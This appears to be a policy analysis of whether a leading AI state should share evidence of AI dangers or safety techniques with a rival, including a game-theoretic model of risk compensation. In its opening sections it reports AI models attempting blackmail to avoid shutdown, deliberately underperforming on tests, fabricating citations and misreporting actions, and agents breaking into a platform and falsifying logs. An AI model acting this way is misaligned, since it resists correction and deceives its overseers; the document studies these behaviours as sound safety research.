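# Sharing evidence of AI dangers with a rival, as distinct from sharing safety techniques

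## What a leading AI power knows about the dangers of its own systems

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States is ahead. The leading country's companies train the strongest systems, so they are usually the first to see dangerous behaviour, such as a system deceiving its testers or breaking into a computer it was not told to access. That country's government can tell its rival what has gone wrong, and it can separately share any methods its engineers have found for preventing it. These two kinds of help may change the rival's behaviour in different ways, and they require the leading country to give up different things.

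Here, "the leader" is the state ahead in AI, and "the rival" is the state behind it, which would receive the information. Evidence of danger is information that changes what the recipient believes about how risky AI systems are. A safety technique is a method that lowers a system's risk or the resources needed to lower it. The gap between leader and rival also matters. In the Voice of America report *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

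### Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Engineers train a modern AI system, or model, on enormous quantities of text and then reward it for answers and actions that score well. They do not write it line by line, and nobody can tell exactly what it will do by inspecting it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The divergence can be trivial, as when a model advises someone to avoid the traffic by walking to the car wash. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, another Washington institute, describes a more serious case, from an experiment that the American developer Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers gave leading models access to the email of a simulated company. The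 models could learn there that an executive was having an affair and that they themselves faced shutdown, and they regularly tried blackmail.

That was a staged test, and critics have called its scenarios unrealistic. CNAS notes that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in ordinary use. According to CSIS, no study has shown that a released model has a lasting goal opposed to human control.

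Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do in fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons, regardless of what it is inclined to do. In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both Washington and Beijing. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and health systems. Such a model would be dangerous even if it obeyed every instruction, because someone could instruct it to attack. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities also make each other worse. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators would have few ways left to correct it or shut it down.

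Safeguards are the measures that developers take against either problem. Some change how the model is trained. Models sometimes learn to cheat on the tasks that earn them rewards, and the habit can spread into sabotage and deception elsewhere. CNAS reports that researchers prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it did not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. Other safeguards restrict what the model can access. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises letting AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) reach only the network addresses on a strict list. The guidance comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, which are the US standards institute, signals intelligence agency and civilian cybersecurity agency.

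### How the knowledge arises

Much of this knowledge comes from tests that developers run before release. They give a model a goal and some tools, then introduce a conflict, such as an instruction that gets in the way of the goal, a threat of shutdown, or a chance to evade supervision. Models increasingly notice that they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic reduced the internal activity associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. In a test by OpenAI, another American developer, and the evaluation group Apollo, a model read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and it reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.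 A bad result in such a test is therefore more informative than a clean one, because it shows at least that the behaviour is possible, while a clean result may only show that the model recognised the test.

Government bodies also test models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to examine major new models before and after release. In June 2026 President Trump went further with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and to offer developers a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency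 (NSA) decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch errors.

The order is about cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as part of a continuing shift in federal attention from alignment to security. If that is right, the US government is better placed to know how well an American model can attack a network than whether the model would do so without being told to.

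Developers learn other things only once a model is in use, because some behaviour appears only over long tasks or repeated exchanges, which short tests miss. They can watch for it in the chain of thought, the running notes that many models write while working towards an answer. When OpenAI tried GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, it found that the model had told users things its own notes contradicted. The model had knowingly made up facts and citations, and had reported doing things that it had not done. This method may stop working, since work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that later models could learn to leave things out of their notes or hide them.

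Accidents are another source of evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. An event does not count if a hacker tricked the agent into it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The best-known incident of 2026 easily fits the definition of a control incident. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

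Investigators of such an event need a lot of material. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent asked to book a flight can appear to have succeeded while making a huge mistake along the way, and that only the full record of its steps will show the mistake (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The developer normally keeps that record.

### Who holds it, and who could pass it on

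AI companies know the most about the dangers of their own systems. According to CSIS, this is because developers, or people working directly with them, do most of the leading safety research, since developers have the unreleased models, computing power, internal logs and staff. Independent evaluators see what a company chooses to show them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation, but as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit evaluators' access and disregard their findings.

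The government has few testers of its own. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that assesses AI models, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The cyber assessments under the June order are classified. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

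AI companies voluntarily provide most of what they tell the government about the dangers of their systems. The October guidance asks developers to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and to a centre at the NSA, but this reporting is voluntary and comes on top of any cybersecurity reporting the law requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part in the testing scheme. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so officials can act forcefully once they know of a problem. The number of people who know about such problems may also grow slightly. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September, and Reuters reported in *US administration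 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. But a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The June order also provides for nondisclosure requirements on the government's early access to models, and a company that gave American officials access on those terms might well object if the findings were shared with Beijing.

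The evidence can also come from outside the state. Companies and researchers publish a good deal, and the blackmail experiment is as available to readers in Beijing as to readers in Washington. Victims can disclose incidents too, as Australia did when it announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The leading power's government therefore mostly has to decide whether to share what is unpublished: unreleased test results, detailed incident records and classified measurements.

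### Why a race tempts both sides to accept risk

Suppose three more months of careful testing would halve the chance that a new model causes a disaster. A country with no rival would probably wait. A country that expects its rival to overtake it in those three months has to weigh the added safety against losing its lead. Waiting also reduces only the risk from its own model, and a rival that hurries may cause a disaster anyway. Both countries can reason this way, and both then take risks that neither would have taken without a rival.

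Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an AI race to become a race to the bottom in safety practice and in the rules that govern it. American officials have at times openly put speed ahead of safety. The Defense Department wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Commercial rivalry within each country also discourages safety work. Hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible measures of whose model is best, so developers find it hard to justify moving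 scarce staff and computing power to problems that may come later.

It is less clear how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues do not think it is yet determined to reach superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than people, and they warn the United States against provoking the race it fears. They also point out that policymakers with no concrete evidence of runaway AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. So a government that accepts the risk may know the danger and think losing the race would be worse, or it may not believe in the danger at all.

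The leader has a selfish reason to care which of these is true of its rival, because an AI disaster can spread beyond the country that caused it. Agents act through the internet, and the breach in Australia involved an American company's system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes a worse case, in which an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in the other superpower, its government might mistake the accident for an act of war. The gravest possibility that Rendall and colleagues discuss is a system that escapes control, copies itself across the world's computers and pursues aims that no country chose. Such a system could harm people in any country, regardless of where it was developed. Whether this will ever happen is disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent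 or higher.

### The leader's choice

The leading power can tell its rival that the systems are dangerous, tell it how to make them safer, do both, or do neither. Doing neither is the default because it requires no decision and because, under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, the government may not have the information.

The strongest reason to share evidence of danger is that a rival that had underrated the risk may slow down for its own sake, without receiving anything that improves its systems. The strongest reason to withhold it is that it may also show the rival how powerful the leader's systems have become, and so persuade it to hurry. Sharing safety techniques makes sense if the rival will probably deploy powerful systems whatever the leader does, since helping it avoid a disaster may protect the leader too. However, a rival that can make its systems safe with less effort may use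 the freed resources to move faster, an effect known as risk compensation.

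## Telling evidence of danger apart from safety techniques

Each of these arguments assumes that the leader can share evidence of danger without sharing safety techniques, or the reverse. This is hard because a single research paper often contains both. The clearest way to tell them apart is by what they change for the recipient. Evidence of danger changes the perceived risk, which is how likely a system's deployer thinks a disaster is. A safety technique changes either the actual risk, which is how likely deploying the system is to cause a disaster, or what it takes to reduce that risk.

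Suppose the director of a Chinese laboratory thinks her new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 10 per cent. After seeing an American test result, she raises her estimate to 8 per cent. Her model is still as dangerous as before, and will remain so unless she delays, restricts or fixes it. If she had instead received a better training method and used it, the true chance might have fallen to 5 per cent while she still believed it was 1 per cent.

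A rough way to tell evidence of danger from a safety technique is to ask who would have no use for it. More evidence is of little use to a developer who already accepts the danger, though that developer can still use a technique. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to spend money on a technique unless it also improves the product. Some techniques do, and a leading developer has the most reason to withhold those.

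### Findings, incidents and capability results

Evidence of danger comes in three main kinds. A misalignment finding is a test result or observation that shows a system is misaligned, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. An incident report describes harm that has occurred or unauthorized action that an AI system has taken, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A sceptic can call the blackmail test artificial, but needs a different explanation for the break-in, perhaps one company's carelessness.

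A dangerous-capability result measures a skill such as hacking. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about its Mythos model's ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. This ability was a main reason the company did not release the model generally.

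A capability result means little without a comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model helps a determined user beyond what public documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous microbe adds little to the risk if a library book explains it equally well. The paper finds that few researchers have run such experiments, so many capability results show what a model can do but not how much it adds to the risk.

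Who could use the capability also matters. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss in unofficial talks, Guest and Williams (2024) separate offensive capabilities from evasive ones. Offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, are useful to a hostile state. Evasive capabilities help a misaligned system escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. It is hard to see how China or the United States could use evasive capabilities against the other, so a leader has less to fear from discussing them.

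### What counts as a technique

Training methods change what a model learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of American and Chinese AI companies, lists several as priorities. One is to filter weapons-related material out of a model's training text. Another is to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model so thoroughly that it is hard to train back in.

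Other techniques control the model's surroundings rather than changing the model itself. Monitoring means watching an agent as it runs, with the ability to stop it. Containment means confining the agent to a closed environment, so that its mistakes stay there. Safeguards against misuse include filters that block requests likely to produce harmful content. These safeguards are awkward to share because the two governments disagree about what misuse is. As Guest and Williams point out, Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and few Americans would consider it misuse to ask for content that doesn't. A filter improved to block bomb recipes in one country might be used to block political criticism in the other.

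The definition of a technique includes cost because a developer can use the savings for more safety work or for something else. If a tool lets two engineers do the monitoring of ten, the developer can keep all ten on monitoring and get five times as much done, or move eight of them to other work.

### Where the two overlap

Tests for cyberattack skills are a difficult case. The score of the leader's model is evidence of danger, but the tests themselves are a safety technique, since they let the recipient find dangers in its own models without designing tests from scratch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, warns that such tests could also help train a model to carry out cyberattacks. The tests need a way to check whether an attack worked, and a developer can use the same check to reward a model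 for succeeding.

The tests can help a developer even if it never trains a model on them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a developer can use a numerical score to see whether it is getting closer to the capability it wants. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can be valuable too. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some later models have the instruction built in. Guest and Williams would therefore share methods of testing for evasive capabilities but hold back those for offensive ones. They acknowledge that a good test of whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own may still help anyone who wants to build a more capable agent.

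Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave in order to study the result. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three such models, one given extra training in medicine, one in finance and one in sport. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its training subject and collected eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the finance model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

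These rates are evidence that misbehaviour learned in one subject can spread to others. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers set out to produce the fault. The models themselves belong with safety techniques, since other researchers can test fixes on them. The method for making them can also be used to damage a model, but a rival gains little from a model that gives bad advice.

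A finding that a known safety technique fails is almost entirely evidence of danger. Guest and Williams give the example of experiments in which deceptive language models remained deceptive after researchers applied existing safety methods. Such a finding should raise perceived risk most among developers who were relying on those methods. It also conveys a little technique, because it saves the recipient from spending money on something that does not work. The details need more care than the finding, because a full account of how a safeguard fails can serve as instructions for getting around it, and the leader's own companies may still be using it.

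Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, mixes evidence and technique in a different way. If researchers find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, the finding is evidence and the method they used is a technique. But RAND reports that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired new designs for the basic components of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer, and were easier to build for developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot freely buy advanced chips. RAND does not name a case, but Guest and Williams cite Hyena, a design connected with handling longer texts. Interpretability work done for safety reasons seems to have contributed to it.

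The efficient design is a gain in capability that came along with the evidence and the safety technique. It doesn't show how dangerous AI is or make anything safer. A reviewer deciding what to release could easily miss it, because the useful idea may occur to a reader rather than to the researchers who did the work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines safety and capability more closely still. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model give more answers of the kind they rate highly. This makes it less likely to produce harmful answers and much better at doing what users ask. Apart from measurements of how well it works, RLHF is all technique. A developer who thought AI safety was nonsense would still want it, because it makes a better product. So a leader that shared such a method purely for safety's sake would also improve its rival's products.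 RAND adds that RLHF can instil Communist Party ideology as readily as a belief in freedom.

### Releasing a result in layers

The leader can release a result in stages, starting with a bare claim, then adding a summary with numbers, the test method, and finally the data and code. Each stage gives the recipient more to work with, and the leader can stop at any stage.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies received the model. Everyone else, including a reader in Beijing, got little more than the claim that a model could do this, and did not learn how to build one or make one safe.

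A summary with numbers adds how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. If the bare claim is "Some models trained on one subject misbehave on others", adding that "360 of 1,344 answers from the medical model were misaligned" helps the recipient judge how seriously to take it. Both are still evidence. Evidence usually becomes technique when it includes the test method, because a recipient that knows what the testers asked, which tools the model had and how they scored its answers can run the same test on its own models. If it also has the data and code, it can do this with hardly any work of its own. In a case like Mythos, the data would include the vulnerabilities themselves, which an attacker could exploit until someone fixed them.

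When a technique is simple, the leader can say that it has found a remedy, but it can hardly describe the remedy without giving it away. For example, anyone who has read about telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable has most of the technique. The same is true of telling a model to "think step by step".

Some methods also reveal more than others. A rival would learn very little about building a better model from the script of the blackmail test, but might learn a good deal from a detailed method for drawing out a model's hacking skills. Some incident records, such as the log of an escape, may show both what the agent did and how its operator caught it. Officials would need to check each result separately instead of applying one rule to every summary and another to every method. But withholding a method makes it harder for the rival to check the claim.

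### How Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues identify three risks when rival states cooperate on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities. It may expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid researchers are trying to defend against AI attacks. It may also give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

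The paper splits the capability risk into advances that everyone gets and advances that mainly help the rival catch up. It then rates four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods of testing models.

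| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

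The researchers conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals, but they do not rule out the other two. No area in the table is rated worse than moderate, which is somewhat reassuring. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, and they do not separately cover training methods such as RLHF, where safety and capability overlap most.

The ratings also concern joint work, which differs from telling a rival something. If the United States sends China a test result, no Chinese engineer gets access to an American system, so most opportunities for harm are removed, though the risk of exposing information remains. The low risk rating for protocols is consistent with the idea that states can agree on what an incident report should contain without teaching each other how to build anything. Evaluations are rated riskier because testing for biological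 or cyber dangers requires much specialist knowledge. Sharing only the general findings of such a test can avoid exposing much of that knowledge.

RAND reaches a similar view and prefers talks on incident reporting and risk management to cooperation on technical matters. It concedes that China's researchers will probably make most of the same discoveries on their own, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is less cautious. It says that sharing much of what safety researchers learn is often in everyone's interest and creates little competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large, because many safety techniques are training methods, and a leading company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

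### Measuring Sheehan's ratio

If many techniques improve both safety and capability, the leader needs a way to decide which are worth sharing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The principle is sensible, but both gains are hard to measure.

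The obvious experiment is to apply the technique to one of two copies of a model and test both. Suppose the share of misaligned answers falls from 26.8 to 20.1 per cent. That is a 25 per cent improvement on the test, but nobody knows how much it changes the chance of a disaster. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that test scores are difficult to translate into a level of risk.

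Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is, but a general-purpose AI system works in too many settings for anyone to write a similar list.

The test might also be measuring general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety tests rose closely with general capability. On such a test, a technique could appear to make a model safer just by making it more capable, and the ratio would make the technique look better than it is. Not every test has this problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that safety and capability improve only partly together. Training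 aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. So Sheehan's ratio needs a safety test that a more capable model does not automatically pass.

A safety technique's average effect on capabilities can hide a large gain in a dangerous area. A gain of 2 per cent across all tasks might be a small improvement everywhere, or a large improvement in cyberattack and none in most other subjects. The leader should not treat these as equal. It would also need to know the effect on the rival's model, which may differ from its own, and how soon the rival would have found the method anyway. The leader would lose almost nothing by sharing a technique that Chinese researchers were about to publish.

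Even perfect percentages would leave out how dangerous the system was to begin with. Making a system 25 per cent safer removes one percentage point of risk if the chance of a disaster is 4 per cent, but only a hundredth of a point if the chance is 0.04 per cent. The rival's gain in capability is the same in both cases. So a leader needs a reasonable estimate of the risk of the rival's systems before applying the ratio.

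It could instead ask how much time the technique saves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. Its fitted estimate is that a company putting all its computing power into safety would take 2.9 months to halve the danger. At that pace a 25 per cent reduction would take about five weeks, so receiving the technique would save the rival roughly that much work. But the estimate is shaky, and the paper says that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less productive than estimated, the technique would save the rival more time.

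Officials could still use the ratio to decide the clearer cases. Guest and Williams suggest sharing methods that detect unusual behaviour, discourage a system from seeking power, or keep several AI systems safe when they interact, because these are unlikely to make a model much more useful. RLHF, by contrast, does make models much more useful. For methods in between, Sheehan suggests that the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing if exchanging technical details looks too risky.

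## Risk compensation: how a shared safety technique can make racing cheaper

Sheehan's ratio does not account for how the rival changes its plans after receiving a technique. Even a technique that adds nothing to capability can put everyone in more danger if the rival responds by deploying a system it had kept in the laboratory. Drivers do something similar if they go faster because their car has better brakes. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

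Applied to two states in a race, the argument has four steps:

1. The technique lowers the chance that the most powerful version of a system causes a disaster.
2. The rival had been holding that version back because of the risk, and now deploys it.
3. The leader, afraid of losing the race, deploys its own most powerful version too.
4. The extra deployments add more risk than the technique removed.

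Any of these assumptions can turn out false. A rival that was already deploying its best systems has nothing left to release, so the technique just makes those systems safer. A rival may also have held back for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. The leader may be far enough ahead to ignore what the rival does. And if both sides do deploy more, the total risk may still fall, just as drivers with seat belts might go a little faster and still die less often.

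Developers do hold systems back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Suppose a Chinese company had held back a similar model, then received an American filter that blocked most requests for help with cyberattacks. The company might decide that the filter was good enough to release the model. To judge whether the world would be safer, we would have to estimate how good the filter is and how much damage the remaining requests could do.

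### How the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model works

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states racing to be the first to use a new technology successfully for military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and can see the other's level as well as its own. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level.

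In every period, the two states move at the same time. Each can wait or deploy a system at any capability level up to its own knowledge level. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying one level below the limit has a smaller probability of disaster, δ₁, because the state understands that system better. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy fully, with risk δ₀, or deploy a limited version, with risk δ₁. A state at level 1 has no limited version, so it must accept δ₀ or wait.

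An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ₁ for a system of capability 1 and σ₂ for a system of capability 2. σ₂ is smaller because the more capable system is more likely to settle the race. The chance of winning is 1 minus the chances of disaster and harmless failure. If the two states deploy systems of different capability, the one with the more capable system goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the systems are equally capable, the order is random. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster and wins as soon as it gets a turn.

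The winner receives 0, the loser receives −e, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster. The number e, which lies between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how bad it is for one side if the other wins, compared with a shared disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. If the race went on forever without a winner, each state would receive a small penalty, less than e.

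The researchers look for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither state could do better by changing only its own. When there is more than one, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster over the whole race. Their results therefore describe a best case, in which the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium.

### A technique that makes the race more dangerous

In the low-enmity example, the leader starts at level 2 and the rival at level 1. Enmity is 0.3, so losing is 30 per cent as bad as a shared disaster. In each period, a state has a 25 per cent chance of learning enough to move up a level (α = 0.25). The limited version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster (δ₁ = 0.05). Systems of capability 1 fail harmlessly half the time (σ₁ = 0.5), and systems of capability 2 only 5 per cent of the time (σ₂ = 0.05).

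What the states do then depends on δ₀, the risk of full deployment.

| Risk of full deployment (δ₀) | Leader while ahead | Rival while behind | Both, once level | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Full | Full | Full | 17.7% at δ₀ = 16.5% |
| About 17% to 20% | Limited | Waits | Full | 9.5% at δ₀ = 18.5% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Limited | 3.7% |

The behaviour and approximate boundaries come from Stafford and colleagues. They plot the overall risk but don't list the values in the last column, which come from solving their equations separately. In the same calculation, the upper boundary is nearer 21 per cent.

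When δ₀ is 22 per cent, both states wait while the leader is ahead. The leader has a 57 per cent chance of mastering the technology before the rival catches up, in which case nobody causes a disaster. In the other 43 per cent of cases, the rival catches up and both states deploy the limited version, which ends in disaster 8.7 per cent of the time. The overall risk is 43 per cent of 8.7 per cent, or 3.7 per cent.

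Now suppose both states acquire a technique that cuts δ₀ by a quarter, to 16.5 per cent. This is the same proportional gain in safety as in Sheehan's example, with no gain in capability. The leader now deploys its best system immediately, with a 16.5 per cent chance of disaster. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the rival takes its turn at the same risk. Including the small chance that the race continues after that, the overall risk of disaster is 17.7 per cent, almost five times what it was without the technique, even though each full deployment is safer.

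The reason is clearest when the two states are level. If both deploy the limited version, each expects a payoff of about −0.22. With δ₀ at 22 per cent, a state that switched to full deployment on its own would expect −0.23, so neither switches. If the safety technique lowers δ₀ to 16.5 per cent, a state that switches alone expects −0.18, so it has reason to do so. The other state would then expect −0.41 if it held back, so it switches too, and both end up at −0.30. Both states have responded sensibly to a safer technology, but they are worse off than they would have been without the technique.

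Even a much better technique would not bring the overall risk in this example back down to the original 3.7 per cent. In the model, δ₀ cannot fall below δ₁, which is 5 per cent here. Even at that floor the overall risk would be 5.3 per cent, because both states would deploy at once instead of waiting until someone had mastered the technology. The rise would be smaller if the two states started in the worse equilibrium that also exists with δ₀ at 22 per cent, where the overall risk is about 10 per cent.

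### Bitter enemies, and a leader that already has the technique

The same technique helps when enmity is higher. If e is 0.6, both states deploy fully even when δ₀ is 22 per cent, because each fears defeat too much to wait. Cutting δ₀ to 16.5 per cent then lowers the overall risk from 23.5 to 17.7 per cent. The paper finds more generally that a safety improvement is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies, because they were already taking the risks that it might tempt milder rivals to take. The published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* accordingly applies its warning, that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit, only to competitors that are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

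However, the model gives both states the same δ₀, so it describes a technique that both acquire together, but a leader deciding whether to share a technique already has it. Letting the two states face different risks separates the effect of the leader's own use from the effect of sharing. These figures come from that extension of the model, not from the paper.

| Overall disaster risk | Neither has the technique | Only the leader has it | Both have it |
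|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.3 | 3.7% | 9.6% | 17.7% |
| Enmity 0.6 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 17.7% |

At low enmity, the leader's own use of the technique raises the risk by about 6 percentage points, and sharing it adds another 8. At high enmity, almost all the reduction in risk comes from the leader's own use. Sharing adds little because the leader goes first and settles the race 95 per cent of the time, so the rival seldom deploys anything. If the two states start level, sharing does more, cutting the risk from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent.

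The model stops the race when one side wins, which probably explains much of why the benefit is small at high enmity. In reality, an American deployment would not prevent a Chinese one, and both countries might run dangerous systems side by side for years. Making the rival's systems safer would then be worth more to the leader than the table shows.

A technique that also improves capability, as RLHF does, may help the rival catch up. At an enmity of 0.3 with δ₀ at 22 per cent, the overall risk rises from 3.7 to 8.7 per cent if the rival draws level. Between bitter enemies, catching up can instead lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a rival that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning may gamble on a system it poorly understands, and that it can become more careful after catching up. A rival too far behind to win this way does not gamble. Helping a hostile rival that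 is far behind could therefore lead it to gamble before it gets close enough to become more careful.

Their main results also held in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, where even the highest knowledge level carries risk, and where more than two states race. Their advice is to consider holding back small improvements until the research has gone far enough to reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making a weaker version safer so that states will choose it over the powerful one.

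The advice about weaker versions doesn't always work in the paper's own example. With enmity at 0.3 and δ₀ at 22 per cent, halving the limited version's risk to 2.5 per cent would leave the overall risk at about 4 per cent, slightly higher than before, because the leader would start deploying the limited version while still ahead. Cutting the limited version's risk to 1 per cent would bring the overall risk down to 1.6 per cent. Extra deployment of either version can offset a small safety improvement more easily than a large one.

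### When compensation is only partial

A jump from 4 to 18 per cent depends on states choosing between a few distinct versions of a technology. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool based on a different model, though its team includes all three people who developed the earlier one. It plots the highest performance that a developer can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains that a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer but also lets companies aim for higher performance. Competition can push them to do so until the whole gain in safety is gone.

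Risk compensation stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer already at the boundary cannot trade extra safety for extra performance, so in this model a safety improvement always reduces its risk. Careless developers are the most likely to be at the boundary. A technique may therefore do the most good when the developer who cares least about safety uses it, provided that someone can get that developer to do so. The group adds that the boundary might move if safer methods made researchers more willing to develop new technology, and some compensation would then return.

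The group does not expect a net rise in risk. That result requires a technique that works equally well at every level of performance, and a particular formula for deciding who wins. The group calls both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

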